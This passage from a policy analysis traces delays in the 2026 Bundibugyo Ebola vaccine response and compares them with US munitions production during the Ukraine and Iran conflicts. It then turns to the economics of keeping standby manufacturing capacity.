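| First volunteer | 24 July (day 68) | 4 August (day 79) | None reported |
| State in early December | In Tumaini | In Tumaini | Not in Tumaini |

IAVI's vaccine had the best evidence of the candidates but was the slowest. It also protected 83% of monkeys that received it after infection, which matters because many people in an outbreak don't learn they were exposed until later. The virus doesn't kill every unvaccinated monkey, so these small studies may overstate the vaccine's protection. But IAVI had no seed stock from which a factory could make human doses. WHO's advisers expected clinical-grade production to take seven to nine months, according to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026). In August, CEPI was still planning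 for Hilleman Laboratories to take over the manufacturing process.

Oxford's vaccine, by contrast, had hardly any evidence behind it, but the Serum Institute knew how to produce it from making other vaccines on the same platform.

A finished prototype would have combined the two by protecting animals, passing an early human trial and leaving a tested seed stock in a freezer. In munitions terms, IAVI's seed stock was a long-lead item that nobody had bought. CEPI's first payment to prepare it was at most $3.2 million. By July, CEPI put the cost of its whole Bundibugyo programme at $525 million.

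Bundibugyo was an easier choice for a vaccine seed stock than most rare viruses. Doctors had known for almost two decades that it could kill a third to a half of its victims, and only four ebolaviruses are known to cause disease in people. Even so, the choice is clearer in hindsight, because a funder in 2025 would have had to choose among many rare viruses, and most of the prototypes would have sat unused.

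### Where the 197 days went

The path of Oxford's vaccine from the emergency declaration to its first use in Tumaini divides into four periods.

| Period | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency declaration to CEPI contract | 17 May to 1 June | 15 |
| Contract to first volunteer | 1 June to 24 July | 53 |
| First volunteer to WHO advisers' recommendation for Tumaini | 24 July to 4 November | 103 |
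| Recommendation to first participant | 4 to 30 November | 26 |

Manufacturing took little of this time. Once the Serum Institute had its starting materials, it took 14 days to produce enough drug substance for the first trials. Its previous record on the platform was 16 days, for a Rift Valley fever vaccine in 2025. By 13 July it had made about 620,000 doses and supplied 4,000 of them for the Phase I trial, according to the University of Oxford's *World’s first Phase I Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial launched* (2026). The vaccine's efficacy trial began 140 days later. Even if everyone needs two doses, the supply would cover 25 contacts per case confirmed in the DRC by the end of November.

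The 14 days exclude making the seed stock, which had to fit into the other 39 days between contract and first injection, along with the animal studies. CEPI concedes that its network had too little capacity for the animal studies at first and had to bring in new partners. Laboratories had the reagents and survivors' blood samples needed to measure immune responses, but lost time arranging permission and transport to move the samples across borders. CEPI does not estimate how long these problems delayed the work. Some of the delay may have come after the first injection, because WHO's advisers wanted to see both animal and Phase I results before they let a vaccine into Tumaini.

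British regulators quickly approved Oxford's Phase I trial. Oxford still needed their permission when it announced the trial on 13 July, and it injected the first volunteer 11 days later.

The longest period was the 129 days between that injection and the vaccine's entry into Tumaini, a late-stage trial. In 2020 Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine took only 35 days to get from its first volunteer to a late-stage trial. The Bundibugyo vaccine had reached its first volunteer 70 days after laboratories identified the virus. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, the fastest, took 65 days from when Chinese scientists released the coronavirus sequence, and the Pfizer-BioNTech and AstraZeneca vaccines took 103. Oxford then lost its lead over Pfizer-BioNTech, entering Tumaini 199 days after the virus's identification, while the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines entered their final trials 198 days after the sequence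 release.

Some of the difference comes from the setting. In 2020 AstraZeneca could recruit at established hospitals in several countries, while Tumaini's researchers had to recruit the contacts of Ebola patients in a region with more than 100 armed groups. But a comparison with Ervebo suggests that much of the delay came from setting up the trial itself.

### The vaccine that already existed

Ervebo has been used against Zaire virus for years, and Gavi, an organisation that finances vaccines for lower-income countries, pays for a stockpile of it. The vaccine therefore needed no production run or Phase I trial, but it was unclear whether it would work against Bundibugyo virus, a different ebolavirus.

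In an experiment published in 2011, three-quarters of the monkeys that received the Zaire vaccine survived infection with Bundibugyo. The virologist Thomas Geisbert argued in National Geographic's *Why existing vaccines won’t help this Ebola outbreak* that this survival rate was too low to justify using the vaccine in the outbreak. He feared that if vaccinated people began to die, the public might turn against vaccines in general, in a place where distrust of health workers had already led to deaths. In May WHO's advisers called the evidence inconclusive and recommended against using Ervebo outside research.

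*Reconsidering the rVSVΔG-ZEBOV-GP vaccine during the 2026 Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (2026), a comment in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, argued on 20 July that the evidence supported giving Ervebo to carefully selected high-risk groups while researchers measured its effect. On 31 July, after new studies in monkeys and ferrets, WHO's advisers changed their position and recommended that Ervebo go into a Phase III trial without a Phase II (WHO, 2026). They also warned that it might prevent deaths without preventing much illness or transmission, according to Clinical Trials Arena's *WHO calls for Phase III Ervebo vaccine trial amid Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak*.

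The stockpile's managers released 20,000 doses for the trial and 50,000 for health workers, and IPPS's *Day 100* (2026) reported that the first shipment had already reached the DRC. But the trial, Tumaini, didn't vaccinate anyone until 23 October. Although Ervebo existed throughout the 159 days before the trial opened, 75 days passed before the advisers recommended it and another 84 before the first injection.

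The first 75 days might have been avoidable. Researchers can look for cross-protection without an outbreak, by testing blood from people vaccinated with Ervebo and by exposing vaccinated animals to Bundibugyo virus. CEPI budgeted $3 million for the blood studies and awarded the grants during the epidemic.

A drug trial indicates how much of the next 84 days might also have been avoidable. PARTNERS, which tests two treatments in people with confirmed Bundibugyo disease, had a protocol by day 15, while the organisers of the vaccine trial were still drafting theirs on day 100. PARTNERS enrolled its first patient on 2 July, day 46, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026). It enrolled its 200th within 14 weeks of the outbreak declaration. A treatment trial is easier to run because patients come to a clinic, whereas staff on a ring vaccination trial have to go and find healthy people.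 That could explain some of the 16 weeks between the two trials' openings, but probably not all of them.

Tumaini's late opening probably delayed the new vaccines too. Oxford and Moderna used different platforms and started their Phase I trials 11 days apart in different countries, yet WHO's advisers recommended both vaccines on 4 November, 12 days after Tumaini opened. Both had produced immune responses without serious safety concerns, and Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) called their animal results encouraging. It isn't clear when those results were good enough for the advisers to act on, but neither vaccine had an efficacy trial to join until 23 October.

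### Whether money held up the response

The first payments came quickly. CEPI signed contracts before it had raised any money specifically for the outbreak. At the end of May, Gavi approved $50 million, which it says was the most its chief executive could approve without going to the board. It set aside up to $40 million of that for access to vaccines, to encourage at-risk manufacture. Gavi offered to share the cost and considered promising to buy doses in advance. Kelland and Geddes call Gavi's support "pull" funding, as opposed to CEPI's "push" funding for research.

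Funding for later stages was less secure. CEPI's *Outbreak emergency response* (2026), an appeal to donors issued in July, put the immediate need at $270 million, of which CEPI had secured up to half. In June the US State Department had promised $50 million to a programme that includes an mRNA vaccine, less than a year after another part of the American government cancelled its mRNA projects. At day 100 CEPI was still $128 million short. Nicole Lurie, who runs CEPI's outbreak response, and her colleague Kelland warned in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that late-stage trials would face "life-threatening delays" without more money.

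The warning is plausible because the funding shortage threatened the stage that ran late. The July budget included $63 million of emergency money for Phase III trials and authorisation of the fastest vaccines. But CEPI described delays as a risk and did not report any. The protocol was unfinished, sample agreements were missing and the decision on Ervebo came late. All three would have taken time even with full funding. Money spent on them in 2025 would have been more useful than the same amount in August 2026.

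### Late detection and weak contact tracing

The 197 days exclude the time the virus spread before it was identified. WHO described a "four-week detection gap", although the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are less than three weeks apart. The real gap may be longer, since Anaïs Legand of WHO's emergencies programme said in May that the outbreak had probably begun a couple of months earlier, according to PBS's *Rare Ebola outbreak poses low risk globally*.

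Laboratories already had tests that could detect Bundibugyo. WHO had listed one for emergency use, but only a reference laboratory could run it, and the machines near the patients could detect only Zaire virus. If the samples of 30 April had gone through a test that covered both viruses, officials could have declared the outbreak 15 days sooner.

Suspected cases rose from 246 on 15 May to more than 900 by 1 June, which implies a doubling time of about nine days. At that rate, the outbreak would have been about a third of the size 15 days earlier. True growth was probably slower, because officials find more cases once they start looking, so the difference in size was probably smaller too. But a smaller outbreak might not have needed a vaccine. The DRC ended its previous Bundibugyo outbreak, in 2012, without one, after 59 confirmed and probable cases.

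The field response remained weak after the declaration. By 15 May health workers had listed only 65 contacts for 246 suspected cases, and several of them fell ill and died before anyone could isolate them. Fighting kept surveillance teams out of some areas and made samples hard to transport.

This also limits what a vaccine can do. Ring vaccination depends on finding contacts before they fall ill, so vaccinators miss any contact the tracers miss. At day 100, Lurie and Kelland judged that surveillance and contact tracing were far too weak to support an effective rollout. An approved vaccine on that date would still have protected health workers, who are easy to find, but it would have reached many other people late or not at all.

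Vaccinating people after exposure may put Oxford's vaccine at a greater disadvantage than it would a single-dose vaccine. WHO's advisers thought Oxford's vaccine would need two doses for the best protection, and Bundibugyo symptoms can appear as little as two days after infection. If the vaccine does poorly in Tumaini among people already exposed, it could still be useful for nurses who receive both doses before caring for patients.

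### Faster than West Africa

In 2026, WHO declared an international emergency 12 days after it received the first report, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic. The first Phase I injection came 80 days after the report. In 2014 it took more than twice as long, even though researchers already had vaccines against Zaire virus in early development. The best of those vaccines became Ervebo, which American and European regulators approved in 2019, three years after the West African epidemic ended, according to Wellcome's *2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026).

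Most of these figures come from CEPI, which would be expected to show progress because governments and charities founded it partly in response to the failures in West Africa. *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026), an outside comparison by Think Global Health of this outbreak with five earlier ones, found that detection was delayed but the early response was prompt. An emergency declaration is also a decision by officials and does not measure how much help arrives. WHO had good reason to act sooner this time because it had been criticised for waiting too long in 2014.

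The speed did not keep the epidemic small. The West African epidemic killed more than 11,000 people over about two years, and this one has killed more than half that number in the DRC in under seven months. The DRC confirmed another 1,395 deaths between 20 October and 29 November, or about 35 a day, according to Xinhua's earlier report and *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026).

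### Did preparedness work?

CEPI believes that preparedness worked where it existed, but that there was too little of it. In *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission*, CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, told Kelland that the outbreak was a "real-world stress test" of the mission, not a failure of it.

CEPI is raising money for its next strategy, and it could cite a fast response as evidence that its investments pay off or a slow one as evidence that it needs more. Predictions that could have turned out wrong are therefore more informative. In June WHO expected candidates to need six to nine months to become ready for trials. Nguyen thought one might enter human testing as early as July, and Oxford's did. That is good evidence for the platform and the warm factory behind it.

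The evidence on the rest of the system is much less favourable. In its 2022 study, CEPI estimated that a vaccine would take 200 to 230 days to authorise if developers could neither skip early human trials nor shorten Phase III. For Bundibugyo, that would mean authorisation between 3 December 2026 and 2 January 2027. Oxford's vaccine entered its efficacy trial only three days before the start of that period, so the response is likely to miss even CEPI's slowest estimate, although the virus belongs to one of the best-funded families.

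The 100-day plan depends on authorising a vaccine based on evidence of an immune response, but nobody attempted this. WHO advised in May that all the candidates should be used only in clinical trials, and CEPI acknowledged at day 100 that scientists still couldn't measure an immune response to Bundibugyo quickly. Opening Tumaini in July would have saved months but would not have produced an approved vaccine by 25 August.

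The number of lives an earlier trial would have saved depends on whether any of the three vaccines works, which no one yet knows. If they all fail, the delay will have set back research but caused few deaths. If one succeeds, the doses that waited from July to November could have protected some of the thousands of people who died in between. Gavi could then add that vaccine to the Ebola stockpile, which so far contains only vaccines against Zaire virus.

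## Warm and cold munitions lines, 2022 to 2026

During the Bundibugyo epidemic, manufacturing was quick but the trials were slow. Munitions already in service need no new trials, so once the military orders more, most of the wait is usually for production. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States gave away large numbers of missiles and shells and then tried to replace them. In 2026 it went to war with Iran, and in 39 days it fired more of some types of missile than its factories normally make in three or four years.

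### What keeps a line warm

American budget documents give three production rates for each missile, and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* defines them. The minimum sustaining rate is the lowest output that keeps production continuous. The one-shift rate, written "1-8-5" in the documents, is what the factory makes with one eight-hour shift a day, five days a week. The maximum rate is what it could make by adding shifts with its existing tooling.

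The PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor for the Patriot air-defence system, has a one-shift production rate of 650 a year and a maximum rate of 2,000, according to *Arsenal of Procrastination* (Ruhe and Cicurel, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank JINSA. The maximum is what the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, could produce if it found the extra workers and parts. Lockheed Martin does not expect to reach 2,000 a year until about 2030, and it is building a new plant to do so. The maximum rate is therefore a poor guide to what a line could deliver within months.

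If orders fall below the minimum sustaining rate, the line goes cold. The workers leave, and they are hard to replace because much of the assembly is skilled handwork. Ruhe and Cicurel report that attrition in the American defence industry reached nearly 15% in 2024, more than double the rate in other manufacturing. At 15% a year, a factory that hired nobody would lose half its workers in a little over four years and about 95% of them in 18 years.

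Loidolt (2025) points out in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* that the equipment for testing finished missiles takes a long time to build and is expensive to keep ready while the line is idle. Parts also become unavailable, because missiles contain commercial electronics that chip makers stop producing long before the missile leaves service. Before chip production ends, the missile manufacturer can buy all the chips it will ever need, known as a "lifetime buy", or it can redesign the missile around a new part and test it again. Engineers on an active line can deal with unavailable parts one by one, while those on a cold line may discover many at once when the emergency order arrives.

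Suppliers need orders too, and many parts have only one supplier. Loidolt cites a government study from the 2010s of 35 important munitions, which found that 98% of the critical components made by lower-tier suppliers, those who sell to the main contractor's own suppliers, had only one source. If one of these companies has trouble, production of every missile that uses its part is delayed. Approving a second supplier can take years of testing.

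Solid rocket motors are the worst case. They have almost no civilian market, so their makers depend on military orders, and mergers have left few makers. Loidolt quotes an estimate that about 1,000 smaller suppliers provide the materials and parts. A fully staffed missile factory with working tools still can't ship missiles if the motor plant is cold.

American orders were low for years before the war with Iran. The Pentagon bought an average of 86 Tomahawk cruise missiles a year over roughly the past decade, though one shift could have made 250. Even in the 2026 budget it bought only 341 PAC-3s, about half of what one shift can produce. Foreign orders used some of the spare capacity.

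### Four missiles after the invasion of Ukraine

Loidolt compared four Army-managed guided weapons that the United States gave to Ukraine before 2024. In each case, officials or manufacturers wanted to raise production. Congress provided money quickly, through five packages of Ukraine funding from 2022 to 2024, and relaxed the contracting rules, but by 2024 the results differed widely.

| Weapon | Line before the invasion | Change in output, 2022–2024 | What held it back |
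|---|---|---|---|
| Stinger | Cold, with no US purchase for 18 years | No deliveries from the new order | Obsolete parts, retired workers, rocket motors |
| Javelin | Close to its minimum sustaining rate | +14% | Rocket motors, labour, tooling and test equipment |
| GMLRS | Active, with over 26,000 rockets bought in 2017–2021 | +40% | Rocket motors, launch pods, ageing guidance parts |
| PAC-3 MSE | Active and expanding, with over 1,000 bought in 2015–2021 | More than +100% | Target seekers, rocket motors |

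The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile from 1981. The Army had stopped buying Stingers because its stocks were full, and was extending the life of its existing missiles while it worked on a replacement. The programme had since started and stopped seven times to fill foreign orders, but the foreign customers supplied many of the rare old components, so these small runs did little to maintain the American supply chain.

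After the United States decided to buy the missile again, funding arrived on 1 May 2022, and the manufacturer had a $624 million contract by the end of the month. But the seeker, the part in the nose that finds the target, contained components that nobody sold any more, so engineers had to redesign it. Most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. Officials first thought production could resume in 2023, but later said the first deliveries would come in mid-2026 at the earliest. That is a wait of at least four years, compared with 24 months for the cold line in the invented example.

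The Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, shows that a running production line can still surge badly. Before the war, production reached the minimum sustaining rate only with the combined orders of the Army, the other services and foreign buyers. Early in the war, the United States gave Ukraine about a third of its Javelins, which would have taken roughly five years to replace at the existing pace. The manufacturer set out to double production, and the Army ordered more than 2,000 missiles in May 2022 alone. The rocket motor supplier then had supply problems of its own and could not keep up with the faster schedule. Army data show that the Javelin's maximum production rate fell after the invasion.

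The manufacturer of GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket with a range of about 70 km, had already dealt with some of these problems. It had bought a lifetime supply of the custom chips in the guidance system. By 2021 it had begun building up a second supplier of rocket motors, and the Army had identified which components in the fuze, sensor, guidance set and motor were going out of production. Motors still ran short after the invasion, and at the end of 2023 the Army needed to restart production of the pods that hold the rockets.

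Loidolt's article gives GMLRS output in 2024 as 14,000 a month, but this is almost certainly a yearly figure. The US Army and its foreign partners bought about 26,000 rockets in the five years before the invasion, and at 14,000 a month the factory would have matched that in about two months. If output was 14,000 a year, the 40% increase implies that it rose from 10,000 a year, which is much more plausible.

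PAC-3 output grew most, although the interceptor is the most advanced of the four weapons. Its programme office scheduled redesigns in advance so that it could anticipate obsolete parts. The manufacturer began expanding the factory in 2019 and happened to finish in late 2022, when Ukraine badly needed interceptors. Before the invasion, it had planned to make 500 a year. It later reached 550, sooner than it had projected.

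Shortages or production problems with rocket motors affected all four weapons. A plan to surge production of one might look feasible but fail if the military also tried to surge others that depend on the same few motor makers.

### Did the earlier orders make the difference?

Loidolt concludes that prewar procurement and the investment that came with it explain the differences, and that emergency money does not. The comparison does rule out slow contracting and weapon complexity as explanations, since contracts came quickly even for the Stinger and the simpler weapons did not surge faster.

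The difference in emergency funding is harder to rule out as a reason the PAC-3 line grew more than the Javelin line. Loidolt reports $755 million of emergency money for PAC-3 investments and $78 million for expanding Javelin production. The two sums may not cover the same things, since the PAC-3 figure includes money for replacing missiles.

The dates favour Loidolt's explanation. Construction of the PAC-3 factory started three years before the invasion, so emergency money can't have prompted it. If output more than doubled to 550 a year, it started below 275, and the manufacturer had already planned at least four-fifths of the increase. Emergency money may have helped it carry out those plans sooner, and may account for the last 50 missiles a year.

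Loidolt acknowledges that the four weapons are not a random sample or perfectly comparable. One especially awkward difference is that the weapons the Army bought before the war were also the ones manufacturers could expect to sell after it. Seventeen other countries use the Patriot, while the Army was already planning to replace the Stinger. A company choosing where to build would have preferred the Patriot even if both lines had been equally warm. A few Stinger orders a year would have preserved the skills and parts but might not have persuaded anyone to build spare capacity.

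Earlier orders also do not guarantee output. Peck (2026) reports in *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell* that the contractor delivered only 1.5% of the M1147 shells due between 2021 and 2026. Loidolt does not claim that procurement alone is enough. Past deliveries are probably a better sign of readiness than past orders, because they show that the workers, machines and suppliers have recently worked together.

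The comparison period also favours decisions made before the war. The PAC-3 expansion took more than three years, so a similar project started in the summer of 2022 would have finished in the second half of 2025, too late to affect output in 2024. Loidolt accepts in a 2026 article that the full results of the emergency investments are still to come.

Some of that later investment is now visible. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* found that listed companies with multiyear production agreements with the Pentagon spent 31% more on plant and equipment in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. L3Harris, which makes rocket motors, has promised more than $1 billion for its Virginia site. If these investments work, they will show that money spent during a crisis can expand a line greatly, though most of the expansion would take until 2030.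 That would not contradict Loidolt's finding about the first two years, when little except earlier preparation had time to affect output.

### Artillery shells and the factory in Texas

The standard 155mm artillery shell is the best evidence that emergency money can raise production quickly. The United States made about 14,000 a month before the invasion and 36,000 a month by March 2026, an increase of 157%. Production of Loidolt's four weapons is not known to have grown that much for any of them. The shell is a simple product, and the factories that make it were already running.

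The target, however, was 100,000 a month by October 2025. The Department of War Office of Inspector General examined the shortfall in *Evaluation of the DoW’s Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Altman (2026) quotes the evaluation's findings at length in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*.

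One set of factories forges the steel body of the shell, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. The bodies are the bottleneck, and the Army had relied on a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, to make 30,000 of them a month. The Army spent $469 million on the plant, which General Dynamics runs. The plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026 it had not produced any bodies that met the specifications.

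The failure came from an attempt to save time. General Dynamics proposed to buy machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, and adapt it to the M795, which is slightly longer and heavier. The machinery was available, and Army officials expected adapting it to be faster than ordering new equipment. They described the plan to the inspectors as "high-risk, high-reward". General Dynamics has since agreed to put in $200 million of its own money and replace the machinery, according to a Bloomberg report that Altman cites.

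Like making vaccine doses before trials finish, the gamble was reasonable, because the Army would have gained months or years if the machinery had worked. But the Army awarded this work without competition and had no substitute when it failed, whereas vaccine funders in 2020 backed several candidates at once. In March 2026 officials still had no plan to make the missing 30,000 bodies elsewhere.

The inspectors calculated that the other three forging plants would reach only 71,000 bodies a month. The Army expects to be able to fill 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, after modernising a plant in Iowa and opening others in Kansas and Arkansas, but 71,000 bodies would use only about half of that capacity. Altman infers from the filling capacity that the Army expects to pass its target, which would also require enough forged bodies. If Mesquite made its planned 30,000 as well, the total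 would be 101,000 bodies a month, just over the target.

Donations, foreign sales, training and testing have reduced American stocks by more than 3.6 million shells since Russia invaded Ukraine. Replacing them would take more than eight years at 36,000 shells a month, or three years at 100,000 a month, even if nobody fired or sold another shell.

It is less clear that 100,000 is the right number. *DOD Munitions*, a November 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Army had based its increase in shell production on events rather than on the Pentagon's total requirement. The auditors warned that without an overall plan, the services might invest in munitions they will have too many of.

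Firing shells also requires howitzer barrels, which wear out with use. The government has one plant that makes them, and it may not be able to keep up with demand. In October the Army began looking for other manufacturers (Peck, 2026, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*).

### Thirty-nine days against Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before a ceasefire in April 2026. In CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, Mark Cancian and Chris Park examined seven types of missile that the United States had used heavily, and estimated that for four of them it might have fired more than half its stock.

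The table compares use with production for four of the seven munitions. The production rates and the numbers of PAC-3s and THAADs fired come from Ruhe and Cicurel. THAAD interceptors hit ballistic missiles at longer range and higher altitude than the Patriot. The number of Tomahawks fired comes from CSIS, because Ruhe and Cicurel use an earlier count of 850. The JASSM is a stealthy air-launched cruise missile. The last column shows how many munitions each factory could have made during the campaign if it had run at its maximum rate from the first day.

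| Missile | Fired in 39 days | One-shift rate (a year) | Years of one-shift output fired | Maximum rate (a year) | Maximum output in 39 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 | About 1,200 | 650 | 1.8 | 2,000 | 214 |
| THAAD | About 200 | 48 | 4.2 | 96 | 10 |
| Tomahawk | More than 1,000 | 250 | 4.0 | 600 | 64 |
| JASSM | About 1,100 | 325 | 3.4 | 860 | 92 |

Even if every line had already been running at its maximum rate, the factories would have replaced only 5% to 18% of what American forces fired. A real ramp-up would have produced less, because hiring a second shift takes months.

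New orders would have made no difference in a war of 39 days. According to CSIS, JASSMs in the 2027 budget take six months to put under contract, another 36 months to first delivery, and 11 more to deliver the rest of the batch. The 36 months include waiting behind earlier orders, which a factory can deliver sooner if it speeds up, but it would still have been working on the first of those orders when the war ended.

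Both sides therefore had to fight with the missiles they had. In PBS News' *U.S. will need years to replenish stockpiles of advanced weapons*, Cancian traces the shortage to the end of the Cold War, when the United States assumed that future wars would be short and regional and would need few munitions. The campaign against Iran was short and regional, but it used more than 11 years' worth of Tomahawks at the recent rate of purchase.

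### How much is left

The size of American missile stocks is secret, so public figures are estimates. Cancian and Park added up the deliveries recorded in budget documents, assumed that missiles last 20 years, deducted 5% for training and testing, and subtracted known use and gifts to Ukraine. They estimated that on the eve of the war the United States had 2,330 Patriot interceptors, 360 THAADs, 3,100 Tomahawks and 4,400 JASSMs (CSIS slide in McGinn 2026, *Accelerating Warfighting Capabilities*).

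Ruhe and Cicurel estimate that about 1,100 PAC-3s, 184 THAADs and 2,250 Tomahawks remained after the campaign. CSIS's higher count of Tomahawks used would leave nearer 2,100. Ruhe and Cicurel also estimate that 1,500 JASSMs remained, far fewer than the CSIS figure minus 1,100, but they count only the extended-range version. The White House has denied that there will be a shortage, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *Analysis Finds Iran War Significantly Depleted Munition Storage* (2026).

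Cancian and Park thought the stocks were large enough for any plausible continuation of the war with Iran, because the heaviest use came at the start. After a week, Iran's drone launches had fallen by 83% and its ballistic missile launches by 90%, so the defenders needed fewer interceptors. Once American forces had destroyed much of Iran's air defence, aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs. A bomb with the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM costs less than $100,000.

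A war with China would be harder to fight this way. China has much stronger air defences, so aircraft might have to keep firing from a distance, and the Patriot, THAAD and Standard interceptors have no good substitute against ballistic missiles. The ceasefire with Iran also failed. Winkie quotes Cancian in *Iran war heats up while US weapon stocks remain depleted* as saying that continued strikes at the new pace would raise the risk in the Pacific.

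Expected recovery times provide another test of Loidolt's argument, on missiles outside the original four. American forces fired similar numbers of JASSMs and Tomahawks, but CSIS expects JASSM stocks to recover within several months to a year and does not expect Tomahawk stocks to recover until late 2030. The Air Force had bought nearly 500 JASSMs a year for a decade, and the line already appears to be running at its surge rate. Tomahawk orders had averaged 86 a year.

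Other estimates make the contrast smaller. Ruhe and Cicurel calculate from delivery schedules that the Air Force will receive about 370 extended-range JASSMs a year through 2029. At that rate, replacing those fired would take three years, which is still faster than replacing the Tomahawks. The comparison supports Loidolt's view that steady buying before a crisis helps, although much of the benefit here comes from missiles already on order rather than from faster production.

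### Larger stocks or faster lines

Some analysts want much larger stocks because a short war can end before production increases. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* proposes sizing them for the worst case, a long and intense war with China, because expanding production takes years.

Ruhe and Cicurel offer a formula. They assume that a war with China would use twice as many missiles as the 39 days against Iran, that a smaller war elsewhere would use the same number as those 39 days, and that the country should keep half as many again in reserve. The total is 3.5 times the use against Iran:

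required stock = (2 + 1 + 0.5) × missiles fired in 39 days

This gives 4,200 PAC-3s, 700 THAADs, 2,975 Tomahawks and 3,850 extended-range JASSMs. At the unit costs on the CSIS slide, buying the missing missiles would cost about $28 billion. In June, the White House asked Congress for $21 billion to replace what the campaign had used.

The weakest number in the formula is the 2, which Ruhe and Cicurel call a back-of-the-envelope assumption. It implies that the United States would use 2,200 JASSMs in about six weeks of war with China. In a 2024 war game that CSIS ran with a congressional committee, the American side used 500 in the first three weeks, less than half that rate. Ruhe and Cicurel answer that the war with Iran showed that the war game's figure was too low. They may be right, but the formula also assumes that a war with China would last no longer than the campaign against Iran. In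 a year-long war, the proposed stock would probably be too small even if the 2 is accurate.

Long wars are the main argument for production capacity. The United States has given Ukraine more than three million shells over four years of war, and no country would have stored that many for someone else's use. Capacity also determines how long a country stays exposed after it uses up its stocks. Building stocks also requires capacity. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, argued that the United States needed large stocks of missiles to deter China, but that the state of its industry would determine whether it could build them. Ruhe and Cicurel want expanded production as well as larger stocks, and estimate that reaching their targets would take 3.5 to 6 years even with full funding from Congress.

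A large stock can also turn a warm line cold. If missiles last 20 years, as Cancian and Park assume, then a stock of 4,200 PAC-3s needs only 210 replacements a year, about a third of what one shift can make.

| Missile | Proposed stock | Replacements needed a year | Share of one-shift output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-3 | 4,200 | 210 | 32% |
| THAAD | 700 | 35 | 73% |
| Tomahawk | 2,975 | 149 | 60% |
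| JASSM (extended range) | 3,850 | 193 | 59% |

New factories make this worse. Lockheed Martin plans to raise THAAD capacity to 400 a year, and 35 replacements would use less than a tenth of that capacity. The Army stopped buying Stingers when its stocks were full, and extending the life of the old missiles delayed even the replacement orders. In Federal News Network's *Closing the missile gap in munitions manufacturing* (2026), Cancian says manufacturers fear building factories and then losing the contracts two years later, when the fighting has stopped.

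Foreign sales can keep a line busy after the home military has bought enough. About half of all new PAC-3s go to other countries. Those countries may have to wait, however, when the United States needs missiles itself. It warned Japan that an order of 400 Tomahawks could be delayed by up to two years. Earlier budget documents showed no THAADs arriving in American stocks between August 2023 and April 2027, but newer ones show deliveries throughout 2026, apparently because the Pentagon moved its own orders ahead of its allies'. In effect, the allies' orders served as an American reserve. Allies who expect this treatment may buy elsewhere, as Switzerland has threatened to do.

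Buying missiles that are easier to make can also shorten the wait. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements for at least 10,000 cheap cruise missiles by the beginning of 2030. Anduril is due to deliver its first 1,000 in 2027, whereas a Tomahawk takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. The schedule for the new missiles may be optimistic, since the buyer and seller both want the programme to succeed and the Mesquite plant was also supposed to be quick.

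## Paying for capacity that stands idle

Missile manufacturers fear they will build factories for a war and lose the contracts when it ends. Vaccine manufacturers face a longer wait for new orders, because the next pandemic may be decades away. A government that wants either industry to keep spare capacity has to pay for it between emergencies and make sure it works.

### Why companies don't hold spare capacity unpaid

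The owner of a spare vaccine factory pays for staff and upkeep every year and earns nothing from it until a pandemic. Even then the price may be low, because governments face pressure to keep vaccines cheap. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) note in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* that COVID-19 vaccines sold for between $6 and $40.

The vaccines were worth far more than that to society. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) argued that "capacity equals speed". A summary by one of the economists, *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (Marginal Revolution, 2021), valued the world's capacity to make three billion courses in 2021 at about $17.4 trillion, or $5,800 a course.

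That average overstates the value of one more factory, partly because the first courses go to the people most at risk. A March 2021 presentation of *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* put the value of additional capacity at $600 to $1,000 a course, which was still at least 15 times the highest price.

A fixed price also gives a manufacturer little reason to hurry, since it earns the same for a dose delivered in December as for one delivered in March. The buyer could penalise late delivery, but Glennerster, Che and colleagues point out in *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* that a penalty anywhere near the social cost of delay would bankrupt most firms.

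Waiting until a pandemic to build vaccine capacity is slow and expensive because manufacturers all need the same equipment and technicians at once, each production line takes months to set up, and regulators have to approve each plant separately. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* that private firms are unlikely to invest as much or as quickly as would be best for society.

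### When standby is worth its cost

Let *c* be the yearly cost of standby capacity and *p* the yearly chance of the emergency. Let L0 be the loss the emergency would cause without the capacity, and L1 the loss with it. The capacity is worth buying if

c < p(L0 − L1)

L1 includes the cost of running the factory in the emergency. The yearly cost includes a share of the construction cost. At 4% interest and 8% depreciation, a $1 billion factory costs about $120 million a year before wages. Any rent the factory earns in normal times reduces *c*.

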